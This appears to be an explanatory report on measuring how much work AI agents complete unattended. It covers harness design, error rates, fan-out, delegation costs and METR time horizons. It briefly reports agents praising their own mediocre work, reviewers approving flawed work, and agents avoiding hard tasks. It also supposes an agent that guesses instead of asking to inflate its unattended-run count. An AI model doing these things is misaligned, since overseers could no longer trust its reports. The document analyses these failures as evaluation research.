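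Some failures only need another attempt. When a server is overloaded or a connection drops, Claude Code's goal command retries up to three times and then pauses. If the user's credit has run out, it clears the goal, since retrying won't help. Retrying is safe only if repeating the action does no harm. The Leeds duplicate, for example, could have come from a program that lost its connection halfway through loading the file and then loaded it again.

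### Helper agents

The main agent can divide the remaining shops among helpers. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's attempt to do this with many agents on one project. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to prevent two of them from taking the same task. Some held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

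Separate roles worked better. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents arranged this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Lin also describes a three-week conversion of part of Cursor's own code that passed automated checks but still needed careful human review. Cursor removed an extra agent for quality control and resolving conflicts because it was a bottleneck.

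For the retailer, it makes sense to settle the shared module before giving each helper ten shops. If the four helpers each designed their own module, someone would have to reconcile them in the morning.

### Tests and reviewing agents

Automated tests are the easiest way to check the work. The retailer's agent can use the old scripts as a standard by running each one beside the new module and comparing the rows. The October duplicates are an exception, so the agent needs separate tests for those.

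For work that is harder to test, another agent can review it. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate reviewer was easier to make sceptical, though this took several rounds of adjustment. Early versions found real problems, then reasoned that the work should be approved anyway. The final reviewer operated the application through a browser as a user would. In a music program built with a later version of the harness, the reviewer found that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything.

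The goal commands check completion in different ways. In Codex, the working model can mark a goal complete after comparing it with evidence such as test results. In Claude Code, a separate, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and judges whether the goal has been met, hasn't been met or is impossible. Anthropic says this evaluator can't run commands or open files. It can detect that the agent never ran the tests, but not that the tests check the wrong thing. For example, if the programmer's tests compared only each shop's total sales, a module that assigned every sale to the wrong day could pass them all.

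### Permissions, budgets and stopping

An unattended agent needs its permissions in advance. Codex automations normally run without asking for approval, and any action outside the sandbox's limits fails. Claude Code's cloud tasks normally use a second model to allow or block actions that would otherwise need approval. Some actions still require a person, as does a run with too many blocked actions, so the agent may have to wait overnight for someone to respond.

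The goal command lets the agent start another turn, but the permission settings still determine what it can do during that turn. Someone who sets a goal but leaves Claude Code in manual mode may come back to find that the agent stopped at its first command, waiting for approval.

The harness also needs conditions for stopping other than success. When an agent reaches the budget for a Codex goal, it should summarise its progress instead of starting new work. In Claude Code, a user can add a limit such as "stop after 20 turns" to the goal. Both products also check for turns in which the model writes text but uses no tools, since an agent that only describes the work isn't making progress.

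### Handing the work back

By seven in the morning, 38 shops pass. Cardiff's and Dundee's files list refunds separately, and the agent can't tell from the old scripts whether to subtract them. Following its instructions, it leaves both scripts alone, opens a draft pull request for the rest and asks the programmer about the refunds. A colleague changed the Leeds script at eight the previous evening, after the agent had made its copy, so the programmer also has to check whether the new module includes that change.

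In Claude Code, the status label "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without reporting a failure. The agent may still have met a blocked website or left the task unfinished, and the user would have to read the transcript to find out. OpenAI sends the results of standalone Codex automations to an inbox called Triage and automatically archives runs with nothing to report. This saves reading, but it depends on the agent recognising what is worth reporting.

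| Function | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to start a run | A request, a schedule or a timed return to an existing conversation | A request, a schedule, a call from another program or a GitHub event |
| Workspace | The user's folder, a worktree or a cloud environment | The user's machine or a fresh clone in the cloud |
| Judge of whether the goal is met | The working model, after checking the evidence | A separate model that reads the conversation |
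| Limit on a goal's length | A budget | A turn or time limit written into the goal |
| Response to a turn without tool use | Doesn't continue automatically | Returns control to the user after several such turns |

### How errors add up

A long job gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error ruins the job, the probability of completing *t* steps is *pᵗ*. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time.

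Now suppose the agent uses tests to catch and fix nine errors in ten. The error rate falls to one in 1,000 steps, so a 100-step task has about a 90% chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a system can complete about ln *s* / ln *p* steps with a given probability of success *s*.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
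|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | About 690 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | About 6,900 |

A small gain in reliability therefore makes much longer jobs possible, and in this formula it hardly matters whether the gain comes from a better model or a better check.

Real errors aren't independent, though. If the agent is wrong about dates, the mistake could affect dozens of shops at once. If all 100 steps depend on one assumption that has a 1% chance of being wrong, each step is still 99% reliable, but the whole job succeeds 99% of the time, and in the other 1% every step is wrong. Shared errors make a clean run more likely than the formula gives, but they make the bad runs much worse. Tests can also miss these errors if the agent wrote the tests under the same assumption.

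Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as they received one word at a time. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best model that answered without reasoning first had a less than 50% chance of still being correct within 15 rounds. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at round 100, including the larger models. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. The task was deliberately artificial, with no tests to reveal a wrong total, so the results are better evidence of what causes such errors than of how often they occur in software work.

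An agent can recover from many errors in software work. If it misspells a column name, the program fails, and the agent reads the error message and corrects the name. The formula counts that error as a ruined job, although fixing it may take only a few seconds.

In measurements of whole tasks, the failure rate also isn't constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need fitted the results of one set of research-engineering tasks quite well. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve and found that, for every model tested, the rate fell as tasks went on. Ord accepts this correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, a constant rate would give it a 25% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 93%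 chance of completing a 12-minute one. The typical value from Hamilton's curve gives about 35% and 84%.

The agent is better at long tasks than the simple formula implies and worse at short ones. Hamilton found an even steeper decline for humans and suggested that they may be better at correcting their errors. Another possibility is that the agent fails early on some tasks, so the ones still in progress are those it was always likely to finish. We can't tell from the curve which explanation is right. The curve is also a poor guide to very high success rates, because another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a task length for 99% success that is twenty times as long.

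Chen and colleagues conclude that the independence of errors is only a useful starting assumption. In one study they review, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to the context window filling up, so better summaries alone might not prevent them.

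### What comes from training and what comes from the harness

Training can teach a model some of the skills that long runs require. Cassano and Rush trained Composer on tasks during which it wrote summaries of its own work. The score at the end of a task applied to everything the model had written, including the summaries, so training reinforced summaries that led to success and discouraged those that lost important information. On Cursor's own benchmark, this training halved the errors due to compaction compared with a carefully written summarising prompt, and the summaries were about a fifth as long.

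The final score is an imprecise signal for training an agent to write summaries, because a good summary gets a low score if the agent makes an unrelated mistake hours later. *RECAP* (2026) proposes an additional training signal that evaluates each summary's effect directly.

Some parts of the harness supply what training can't put into a model, such as a schedule, a persistent log or a locked database. Other parts compensate for a particular model's weaknesses and can become unnecessary. Anthropic's fresh starts helped Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early. The next model Anthropic used, Opus 4.5, largely lacked that habit, so Anthropic removed the fresh starts. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into stages, and the building agent still worked coherently for over two hours. The reviewer remained useful for tasks at the edge of what the model could do alone.

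It is harder to say how much each contributes to a finished job. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the same request for a game maker with and without the full harness. Without it, the central feature didn't work, as characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. With it, the game was playable, although a wall blocked the way. But this was only one request, and the full harness cost over 20 times as much, so some of the improvement may have come simply from spending more. Chen and colleagues found no controlled comparison that settles the question, and they note that beyond a certain point, more elaborate harnesses make performance worse.

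### Failures particular to long runs

An agent can drift from its goal even if every step seems reasonable. The retailer's agent might find untidy code in the Leeds script, clean it up, notice the same problem in the payroll program and spend two hours there. A programmer watching the screen would stop it at payroll. Restating the goal helps, but Lin found that Cursor's agents also needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision.

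Stale assumptions are a different problem, because the agent may be pursuing the right goal with old information. For example, the agent's copy of the Leeds script was accurate when it started, but became out of date when the colleague changed the script. The agent couldn't tell this from its copy alone. It would discover the problem if it compared its work with the current main version before finishing.

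An agent that loops without making progress is hard to detect. The safeguards in Codex and Claude Code look for turns without tool calls, but an agent that runs the same failing test 50 times calls a tool every time. A stronger check would measure whether anything has changed since the last attempt, such as whether more shops now pass. Even that can mislead, because an hour spent ruling out possible causes may be useful even if the number of passing shops stays the same.

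Such a loop can cost a good deal before anyone notices. Anthropic's music program took about four hours and $124 in model use, and that run was productive. Vaughan warns that a fast model can overshoot its Codex budget before the instruction to wrap up arrives, and advises also setting a spending limit on the account. In Claude Code, scheduled tasks draw on the user's subscription, but if an organisation has enabled usage credits, they can continue at metered rates after the subscription limit. The goal display shows how many tokens a job has used, but resuming a session resets the count, so earlier use is left out.

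## Why count the work an agent finishes without a person, and when does the count mislead?

The usual reason for counting unattended work is that people's time is expensive. If the finance manager has to sit beside her agent while it looks for the duplicated sales file, the retailer pays for both the agent and her morning. If she can leave it alone, she has the morning free for other work, and she could have three other agents working on other problems. Investors and vendors describe and sell agents on this basis.

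### Who holds the view

In its January 2026 essay *2026*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital calls the AI applications of 2023 and 2024 "talkers" and predicts that those of 2026 and 2027 will be "doers". It expects doers to work all day, several at a time, while their users move from doing the work to managing a team of agents. Sequoia defines artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed meaning, as "the ability to figure things out", and one of its tests is whether a company can hire an agent.

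The essay's main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches job titles, switches to conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following online, and looks for people who have recently been posting less, since that can mean they are unhappy at work. It ends with one candidate and a draft email to her. The essay gives the total time as 31 minutes, but this is the agent's time, and the example ends before we learn whether the candidate is interested or any good.

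Sequoia discloses its position ("We are investors") and admits that agents still fail, sometimes by confidently taking the wrong path. But it profits when the companies it backs grow, and the essay urges founders to build agents and charge for outcomes. Customers will pay more for a product that replaces hours of labour than for one that helps people do the work.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, which sells agents, has described them in similar terms for years. According to Recall, a service that summarises videos, he defined an agent in one interview as something that can take on a long task with minimal supervision. His fuller descriptions give people a larger role. In a 2024 interview quoted by Spyglass, he described an ideal helper that attempts a complex task but comes back with questions if it needs to. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he imagined a software agent that could handle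 tasks lasting up to a couple of days but would still need "lots of human supervision and direction".

Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, has created a unit for counting the work agents do. *The Agentic Work Unit* defines it as one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent, and contrasts it with tokens, which measure only how much text an AI produces. The company reports 2.4 billion units to date, including 771 million in a single quarter, and says its own AI support agents handle 96% of cases "autonomously".

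The detailed definition is much looser than the headline suggests. A unit can be a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool invoked, so an agent that runs the same failing test 50 times has done 50 units of work, and a chat assistant does one with each reply. Salesforce's total also includes AI searches and file summaries in Slack, which people ask for and read on the spot. The total measures how busy the platform is, which is useful to a company that wants to show growth, but not whether anyone used the results. The 96% figure is closer to a count of unattended work, though Salesforce doesn't say how many of those customers had to come back.

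### One person's attention

The commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. If a person has to supervise an agent throughout, the agent saves little labour, and nobody can run many at once. Robotics researchers made this precise more than twenty years ago.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), begin with neglect tolerance, which is how long a user can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. In their simplest example, the user gives a robot a compass direction and can do something else while it drives that way, until it meets a tree or a rock and stops. Interaction effort is roughly the time it takes to get the robot going again.

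If an agent runs for *N* minutes for every *I* minutes of attention, it takes up *I* / (*N* + *I*) of one person's time. The inverse of that fraction is what Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep working:

fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I*

An agent that runs for 45 minutes after five minutes of instruction takes up five minutes of a person's time in every 50, so one person can manage ten such agents. If each result also needs 20 minutes of review, the person spends 25 minutes in every 70, and fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage, falls to 2.8. The agent's unattended run time is still 45 minutes, so a report of that figure alone wouldn't show the difference.

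The formula also shows that a longer run helps only if the agent gets more done per minute of a person's attention. If each run completes one job, someone managing as many agents as the formula allows finishes one job for every *I* minutes of her attention, whatever *N* is. That comes to 12 jobs an hour when *I* is five minutes and 2.4 when it is 25. An agent that took 90 minutes over the same job would raise fan-out from 10 to 19 without finishing any more jobs. Olsen and Goodrich noticed the same problem with robots, since a user can ignore a robot for longer if it drives more slowly.

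Ten agents is also a best case. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula assumes an operator who serves one robot after another and never responds to a false alarm. Real agents may all finish at the same time, leaving most of them waiting for the operator. Olsen and Goodrich add that each extra robot gives the user more to remember, so interaction effort rises with the number of robots.

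Most of that effort is thinking, which is hard to time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then calculated the interaction effort from those figures. The same method could work in an office. If agents run for 45 minutes and a programmer can keep only three of them busy, each run takes about 22 minutes of her attention.

Some experience supports counting the work an agent finishes without a person. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* reports that the most successful users of Codex run many tasks in parallel and produce ten or more pull requests a day, which nobody could do while watching each task. But a pull request is a proposal that still needs review, and reviewing ten of them at 20 minutes each would take more than three hours.

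Olsen and Goodrich themselves called robots that do many tasks with no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal", because people want a robot that does what they ask when they ask for it.

### When delegating a job saves time

Fan-out takes it for granted that each run produces something usable. To decide whether to hand over a particular job, one also has to know how often the agent succeeds. Let *s* be the minutes it takes to specify the job, *r* the minutes to review the result, *p* the probability that the result is good, and *h* the minutes the person would need to do the job herself. If she does it herself whenever the agent fails, the expected human time is:

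*s* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*

Suppose a job would take the retailer's programmer two hours. She needs 10 minutes to describe it to the agent and 20 to review the result, and she does the job herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, her expected time is 10 + 20 + 48 = 78 minutes, so delegating saves her 42. If it succeeds 20% of the time, her expected time is 126 minutes, six more than if she had done the job herself. The break-even success rate is (*s* + *r*) / *h*, where *s* is the time to describe the job, *r* is the time to review the result, and *h* is the time to do the job herself. Here it is 25%.

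Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did a similar calculation with real data in *GDPval*. They collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other professionals compare unlabelled work from AI models and human experts. On the 220 tasks used for the calculation, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the job and 109 to assess a result. Their formula adds the model's running time, the review time, and the expert's time multiplied by the share of tasks where the model's work didn't beat the expert's. It leaves out *s* because the benchmark's instructions were already written.

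GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and won 39% of the comparisons, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as she would have alone.

| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speed-up counting only the model's time | Speed-up with review and one attempt | Speed-up with review and repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
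| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-4o has the best figure in the column that leaves out people's time and the worst in the two that include it. Anyone who used it on these tasks would have lost time, and more time if they had asked it to try again.

The calculation uses a strict standard, counting work that is only slightly worse than an expert's as a failure that the expert must redo from scratch. When other professionals reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If a manager accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic work, the success rate would be roughly 82%, and the job would go a little over twice as fast.

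In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates the limits of the speed-up without choosing a figure for acceptable work. If every rejected draft needs a complete redo, the speed-up is 1.12. If every fault is trivial to fix, it is about 3.6, because the expert still spends 109 minutes reading. These figures are for 2025 models. Later models produce acceptable work more often, but even a perfect model would have the same upper limit. The only ways to exceed it are to review faster or to skip some of the review, and a count of unattended work doesn't distinguish between them.

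### Easy tasks

The simplest way to raise the share of jobs an agent finishes alone is to give it easier jobs. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 80 routine stock queries and 20 investigations in October. It finishes 90% of the queries and 30% of the investigations without help, or 78 of the 100 jobs. The company then installs a better model and trusts it with more difficult work. In November the agent gets 40 queries and 60 investigations, and finishes 95% of the queries and 50% of the investigations without help. Its unattended share falls to 68%, even though it has improved at both kinds of work.

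Easy jobs also tend to be short, and short jobs leave less time to save. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks that take an expert under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. But if a job takes the programmer 25 minutes, and specifying and reviewing it take 30, she loses five minutes by delegating it, even if the agent always succeeds. A department that delegated only jobs like that could report an unattended share of 100% and be slower than before.

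Selecting tasks by their test results can overstate an agent's reliability, even when nobody intends it. A company might try an agent ten times on each of its tasks and call a task reliable if at least nine attempts pass. Lijo calculates what happens if the agent's true success rate is 80% on every task. Nearly 38% of the tasks qualify by luck alone, and their average success rate in those trials is 93%. If the company then lets the agent do them unattended, one in five attempts will fail. The company can correct the estimate without running more attempts by using half of them to choose the tasks and the other half to measure reliability.

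### Human work outside the run

An unattended run begins after somebody has set it up and ends before anybody reads the result. Both can take longer than the job.

OpenAI describes one of its own teams that decided to write no code by hand. Early progress was slow because the agent, Codex, lacked the tools and structure it needed, and building them became the engineers' main job. A count of the code Codex wrote alone would be accurate but would omit this work. Olsen and Goodrich count such work as interaction. They describe robots that run by themselves for a long time only because their designers keep reprogramming them. The time when anyone can ignore such a robot is a small fraction of the time people spend on it.

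An agent can save more time than it takes to set up if there are enough jobs. Suppose the retailer's programmer spends a 40-hour week preparing an agent for the two-hour job above and saves 42 minutes each time she uses it. She recovers the 40 hours on the 58th job. The setup is worthwhile for a daily task, but she would need over 14 years to recover the time on a quarterly one.

People also can't reliably judge how much time they have saved. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. They took about 19% longer when AI was allowed, and Lijo notes that they had misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. The developers were using early-2025 tools, and METR's follow-up later that year found returning developers working faster with AI. The misjudgement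 is still a reason to be careful with figures like the 50,000 hours Salesforce says it saved its sales staff, because the company doesn't explain how it measured them.

### Errors that nobody notices

Lijo distinguishes two ways of thinking about saved time. The stopwatch view counts only the time on the clock. The ledger view compares two whole ways of working, including the errors each lets through. He imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the look of the draft and sends it after six minutes. On the stopwatch view, the second analyst saved 28 minutes more than the first. On the ledger view, that saving is offset by the time that whoever finds the wrong figures will have to spend dealing with them.

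The delegation formula assumed that the programmer's review catches every failure, but it can also show how much time missed mistakes take up later. Suppose that in one job out of ten a mistake gets past her and takes ten hours to fix once somebody finds it. The table uses the same two-hour job and, in the first three rows with an agent, the same 60% success rate. For simplicity, it assumes the programmer makes no mistakes of her own.

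| How the job gets done | Human minutes recorded | Minutes including later repairs | Unattended run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer does it herself | 120 | 120 | No |
| Agent, with a review that catches every failure | 78 | 78 | Yes |
| Agent, with a review that misses a mistake in one job out of ten | 66 | 126 | Yes |
| Agent, with no review | 10 | 250 | Yes |
| Agent that asks one question, with a review that catches every failure | 57 | 57 | No |

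Missed mistakes lower the recorded time because the programmer doesn't redo work she believes is correct. The row with no review has the lowest recorded time but the highest total. Skipping the review would still save time overall here if a mistake took less than 170 minutes to repair. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on how long mistakes take to repair, which a count of unattended jobs leaves out.

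An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, gives evidence of the same pattern in people. Consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took about 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred. Lijo calculates that this was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo. He doubts that many clients would accept that.

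An inflated success rate can let more errors through by discouraging checks. Lijo had one AI model review briefs drafted by another. Each brief contained nine figures from company accounts, and he put one wrong figure into 30% of the drafts. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked every draft and no wrong figure reached the final version. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected it.

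The problem was the 3% figure, not carelessness by the reviewer. The reviewer's instructions set a price on each check and each missed error, and at 3% a full check wouldn't have been worthwhile. The experiment involved one model and 40 drafts, and Lijo says it isn't direct evidence about people. Still, a company could easily recreate the conditions by counting every unchallenged job as a success. Undetected errors would then raise the success rate, which would seem to justify less checking and so leave more errors undetected.

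The worst errors also matter more than their small number would suggest. Professionals rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing work in GDPval as catastrophic, which includes insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time savings don't include the cost of such mistakes.

### Guessing instead of asking

The last row of the table is the only one where the agent stops to ask the programmer a question. Answering takes her three minutes and raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%. Her expected time falls from 78 minutes to 57, but the run no longer counts as unattended, so an agent tuned to maximise its share of unattended runs would have guessed instead of asking.

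For this job, a three-minute question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than two and a half percentage points. This calculation leaves out that the question may interrupt her other work, and that a question at three in the morning can delay the run until nine. Agents that ask about every trivial choice are a nuisance, but the threshold is low for any fairly long job because a wrong guess can waste all the work.

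Ordinary requests often leave out information. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of this by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, omitting details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. It could not ask questions in the benchmark, so the experiment shows how much the missing details mattered, but not whether GPT-5 would have asked for the right ones.

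The retailer's overnight agent finished 38 shops and asked the programmer about the refunds at the other two, Cardiff and Dundee. If it had guessed, she would have seen 40 finished shops, but two might have had the wrong revenue. Sequoia's imaginary recruiter could also ask about many things, such as the salary and whether the founder would like more than one name. It also guesses that a candidate who posts less often is ready to leave her job, when she may only have had a busy quarter.

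### Counting accepted work

Defenders of the measure can accept most of this criticism and reply that it calls for a better count. Unattended work should count only if somebody accepts the result, and each type of task should have its own figure, so that the results for stock queries don't obscure those for investigations.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) proposes that software teams record the longest successful unattended run "with accepted work", the review time and token cost for each accepted change, and how often changes need rework, defects escape, and the agent asks for clarification. He warns against treating autonomy as a badge and against accepting an agent's summary of its work in place of a review. A payment system with strong tests and an easy way to undo changes may allow more agent autonomy than a set of documents with no agreed source of truth, even though payments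 sound more dangerous.

This is an improvement. With review time and rework recorded, the 2.8 agents in the fan-out example would no longer look like ten. Some tests of agents already apply the acceptance rule. The Remote Labor Index, for example, counts a freelance project only if the result is at least as good as a professional's. Sequoia's advice to charge for outcomes could also help, since a customer who pays only for accepted work has a reason to reject bad work.

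Counting accepted work still depends on the reviewer's judgment. A tired reviewer accepts more, and so does one whose manager wants a higher figure. Osmani's longest successful run is also a weak measure on its own, because it records only the best run of the year and can grow when the agent slows down. His defect rate is needed to check the other measures, and it requires someone to look for defects after the work has been released.

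Lijo proposes checking a sample of finished work without telling the checker whether a person or an agent produced it. People make mistakes too, and an agent that catches some of them may leave fewer in total. He also gives a rule for when a company can stop reviewing. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some level *q*, it needs about 3 / *q* checked results in a row with no errors. For an error rate below 1%, that means about 300 error-free results on the same kind of task. A support team with thousands of similar cases could reach that number in a week or two, but a team that writes four board papers a year could not realistically reach it.

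When each task in an experiment is done only once, either with AI or without it, nobody can observe how long it would have taken the other way. Researchers can therefore estimate AI's average effect, but they can't measure the share of tasks on which AI helped. In METR's study of developers, Lijo finds that this share could be anything from 3% to 82%.

### Disengagements in self-driving cars

For over a decade, California kept a count of unattended work by self-driving cars. From 2014, companies testing the cars on public roads had to report how far they drove and how often they disengaged. A disengagement meant that the system failed and switched off, or that the test driver had to take over for safety (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Miles per disengagement became the most widely quoted figure.

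For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo, 12,221 for Cruise, about 1,700 for Zoox and 118 for Apple. Apple's figure was up from about one mile the year before, but the company had also cut its testing significantly. Tesla reported no disengagements, but on a single 12-mile journey, which is too little driving to show how reliable its system was.

The companies disliked the measure for reasons that carry over to agents. Human drivers intervene less on highways than in crowded cities, so a company could improve its figure by testing on easier roads. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt's complaint that the count was pushing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places. He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over only as a courtesy to other road users. Chris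 Urmson, the head of Aurora, worried that test drivers might hesitate to take control if they knew that each intervention would count against the company. He called this an "odd incentive", and it could also be dangerous.

Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, thought some of these objections were valid and others disingenuous, since the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. But resentment over poor results doesn't explain all of the criticism, because Waymo had the best figure of the four and still argued that the metric offered no relevant insight into what its cars could do. California's Department of Motor Vehicles agreed that the reports weren't meant for comparing companies, but people used them that way because they were the only standard figures available to the public.

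In April 2026 the California DMV dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the old rule produced too many reports of routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. Companies now report total miles, system failures in which a test driver took over, hard braking during tests, and every case where a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. For a stuck car, the report includes how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The department had previously learned of such cases from the news and social media. Disengagement reports covered only testing, but the new reports, except those on hard braking, also cover cars in commercial service.

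A self-driving car's disengagement at least showed that a trained driver watching the road had seen a reason to step in. Nobody watches an agent that runs overnight, so it can go months without an intervention even if it works badly. The closest equivalents to California's new measures would be runs that stalled without alerting anyone, changes that someone later had to reverse, and how long each problem lasted before a person found it.

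## What do tests of unattended work measure?

A company's count of the jobs its agents finished depends on which jobs came in and which mistakes somebody noticed. A test is more controlled, because every model attempts the same tasks and the testers have a way to judge the results. But tests of long, unattended work report different quantities, and people often quote one as if it were another. Some tests report run time, which is the clock time an agent works before it stops. Some report the difficulty of the task, usually as the hours a human expert would need. Others report the share of jobs that an agent finishes acceptably.

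The retailer's overnight job can be measured in all three ways. The agent ran for 13 hours, from six in the evening until seven in the morning. The programmer had expected the job to take her a week, or about 40 hours, which is a rough measure of its difficulty. The agent finished 38 of the 40 shops, or 95%. An advertisement could truthfully claim 13 hours of work, a week of work or 95% success for the same night. The 95% also depends on counting each shop as a separate job. If replacing all 40 scripts counts as a single job, the agent didn't finish it.

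### Run time and the slowed-down program

A long run is not evidence of more work or harder work, because any program can run for 30 hours. Suppose a script copies 3,600 files in a few minutes. If a programmer adds a 30-second pause after each file, the script will work unattended for 30 hours and copy the same files. When two agents produce the same result, the faster one is normally better.

Even if nobody adds pauses on purpose, an agent runs longer when its model produces text slowly, when it has to wait for a server, or when it repeats a failing test all night.

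Long runs can still be meaningful despite this objection. Unlike a copying script, a language model can lose track of its goal, so 30 hours of coherent work on a hard problem would be impressive. To tell whether an agent did that, we need to know what it produced and how long a person would have needed to produce it. Without those two facts, a claim of 30 hours could equally describe a very capable agent or a very slow one.

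Some tests now report run time next to the score. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer, and its tasks take an agent a good part of an hour or more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, using simulated timings, that the new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Ranking the two by how long they worked alone would put the lower-scoring model first.

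### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of long work. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes to do the task.

The version of the test METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each has written instructions and an automatic scorer that passes or fails the result. METR wants each long task to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each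 fix reveals a new problem.

METR measures how long a task takes people by paying professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. In the original study, according to a review on emptysqua.re, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in two hours and eight hours, the task's length is four hours, rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the tasks had too few valid successes, so METR used an expert's figure for those instead.

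The model then attempts each task alone, in a harness that provides tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the usual number of attempts as six. The result does not depend on how long the model takes.

### Working out the curve

METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

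Here *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and *p* is one half. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length from five minutes to ten changes the odds by the same factor as doubling it from five hours to ten.

The same formula is easier to use by hand if it is written with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

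*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, which together determine *b*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's data file for Claude Opus 4.6, giving a 50% horizon of about 12.0 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes (1.17 hours). The odds of success at the 80% horizon are 4 to 1, so 4 = (12.0 / 1.17)^*b*, and *b* is ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.59.

For an eight-hour task, the odds of success are then (12 / 8)^0.59, or about 1.27, which is a 56% chance. The table gives the same calculation for three other models. The horizons and their 95% intervals are METR's, and the last three columns are calculated from the formula.

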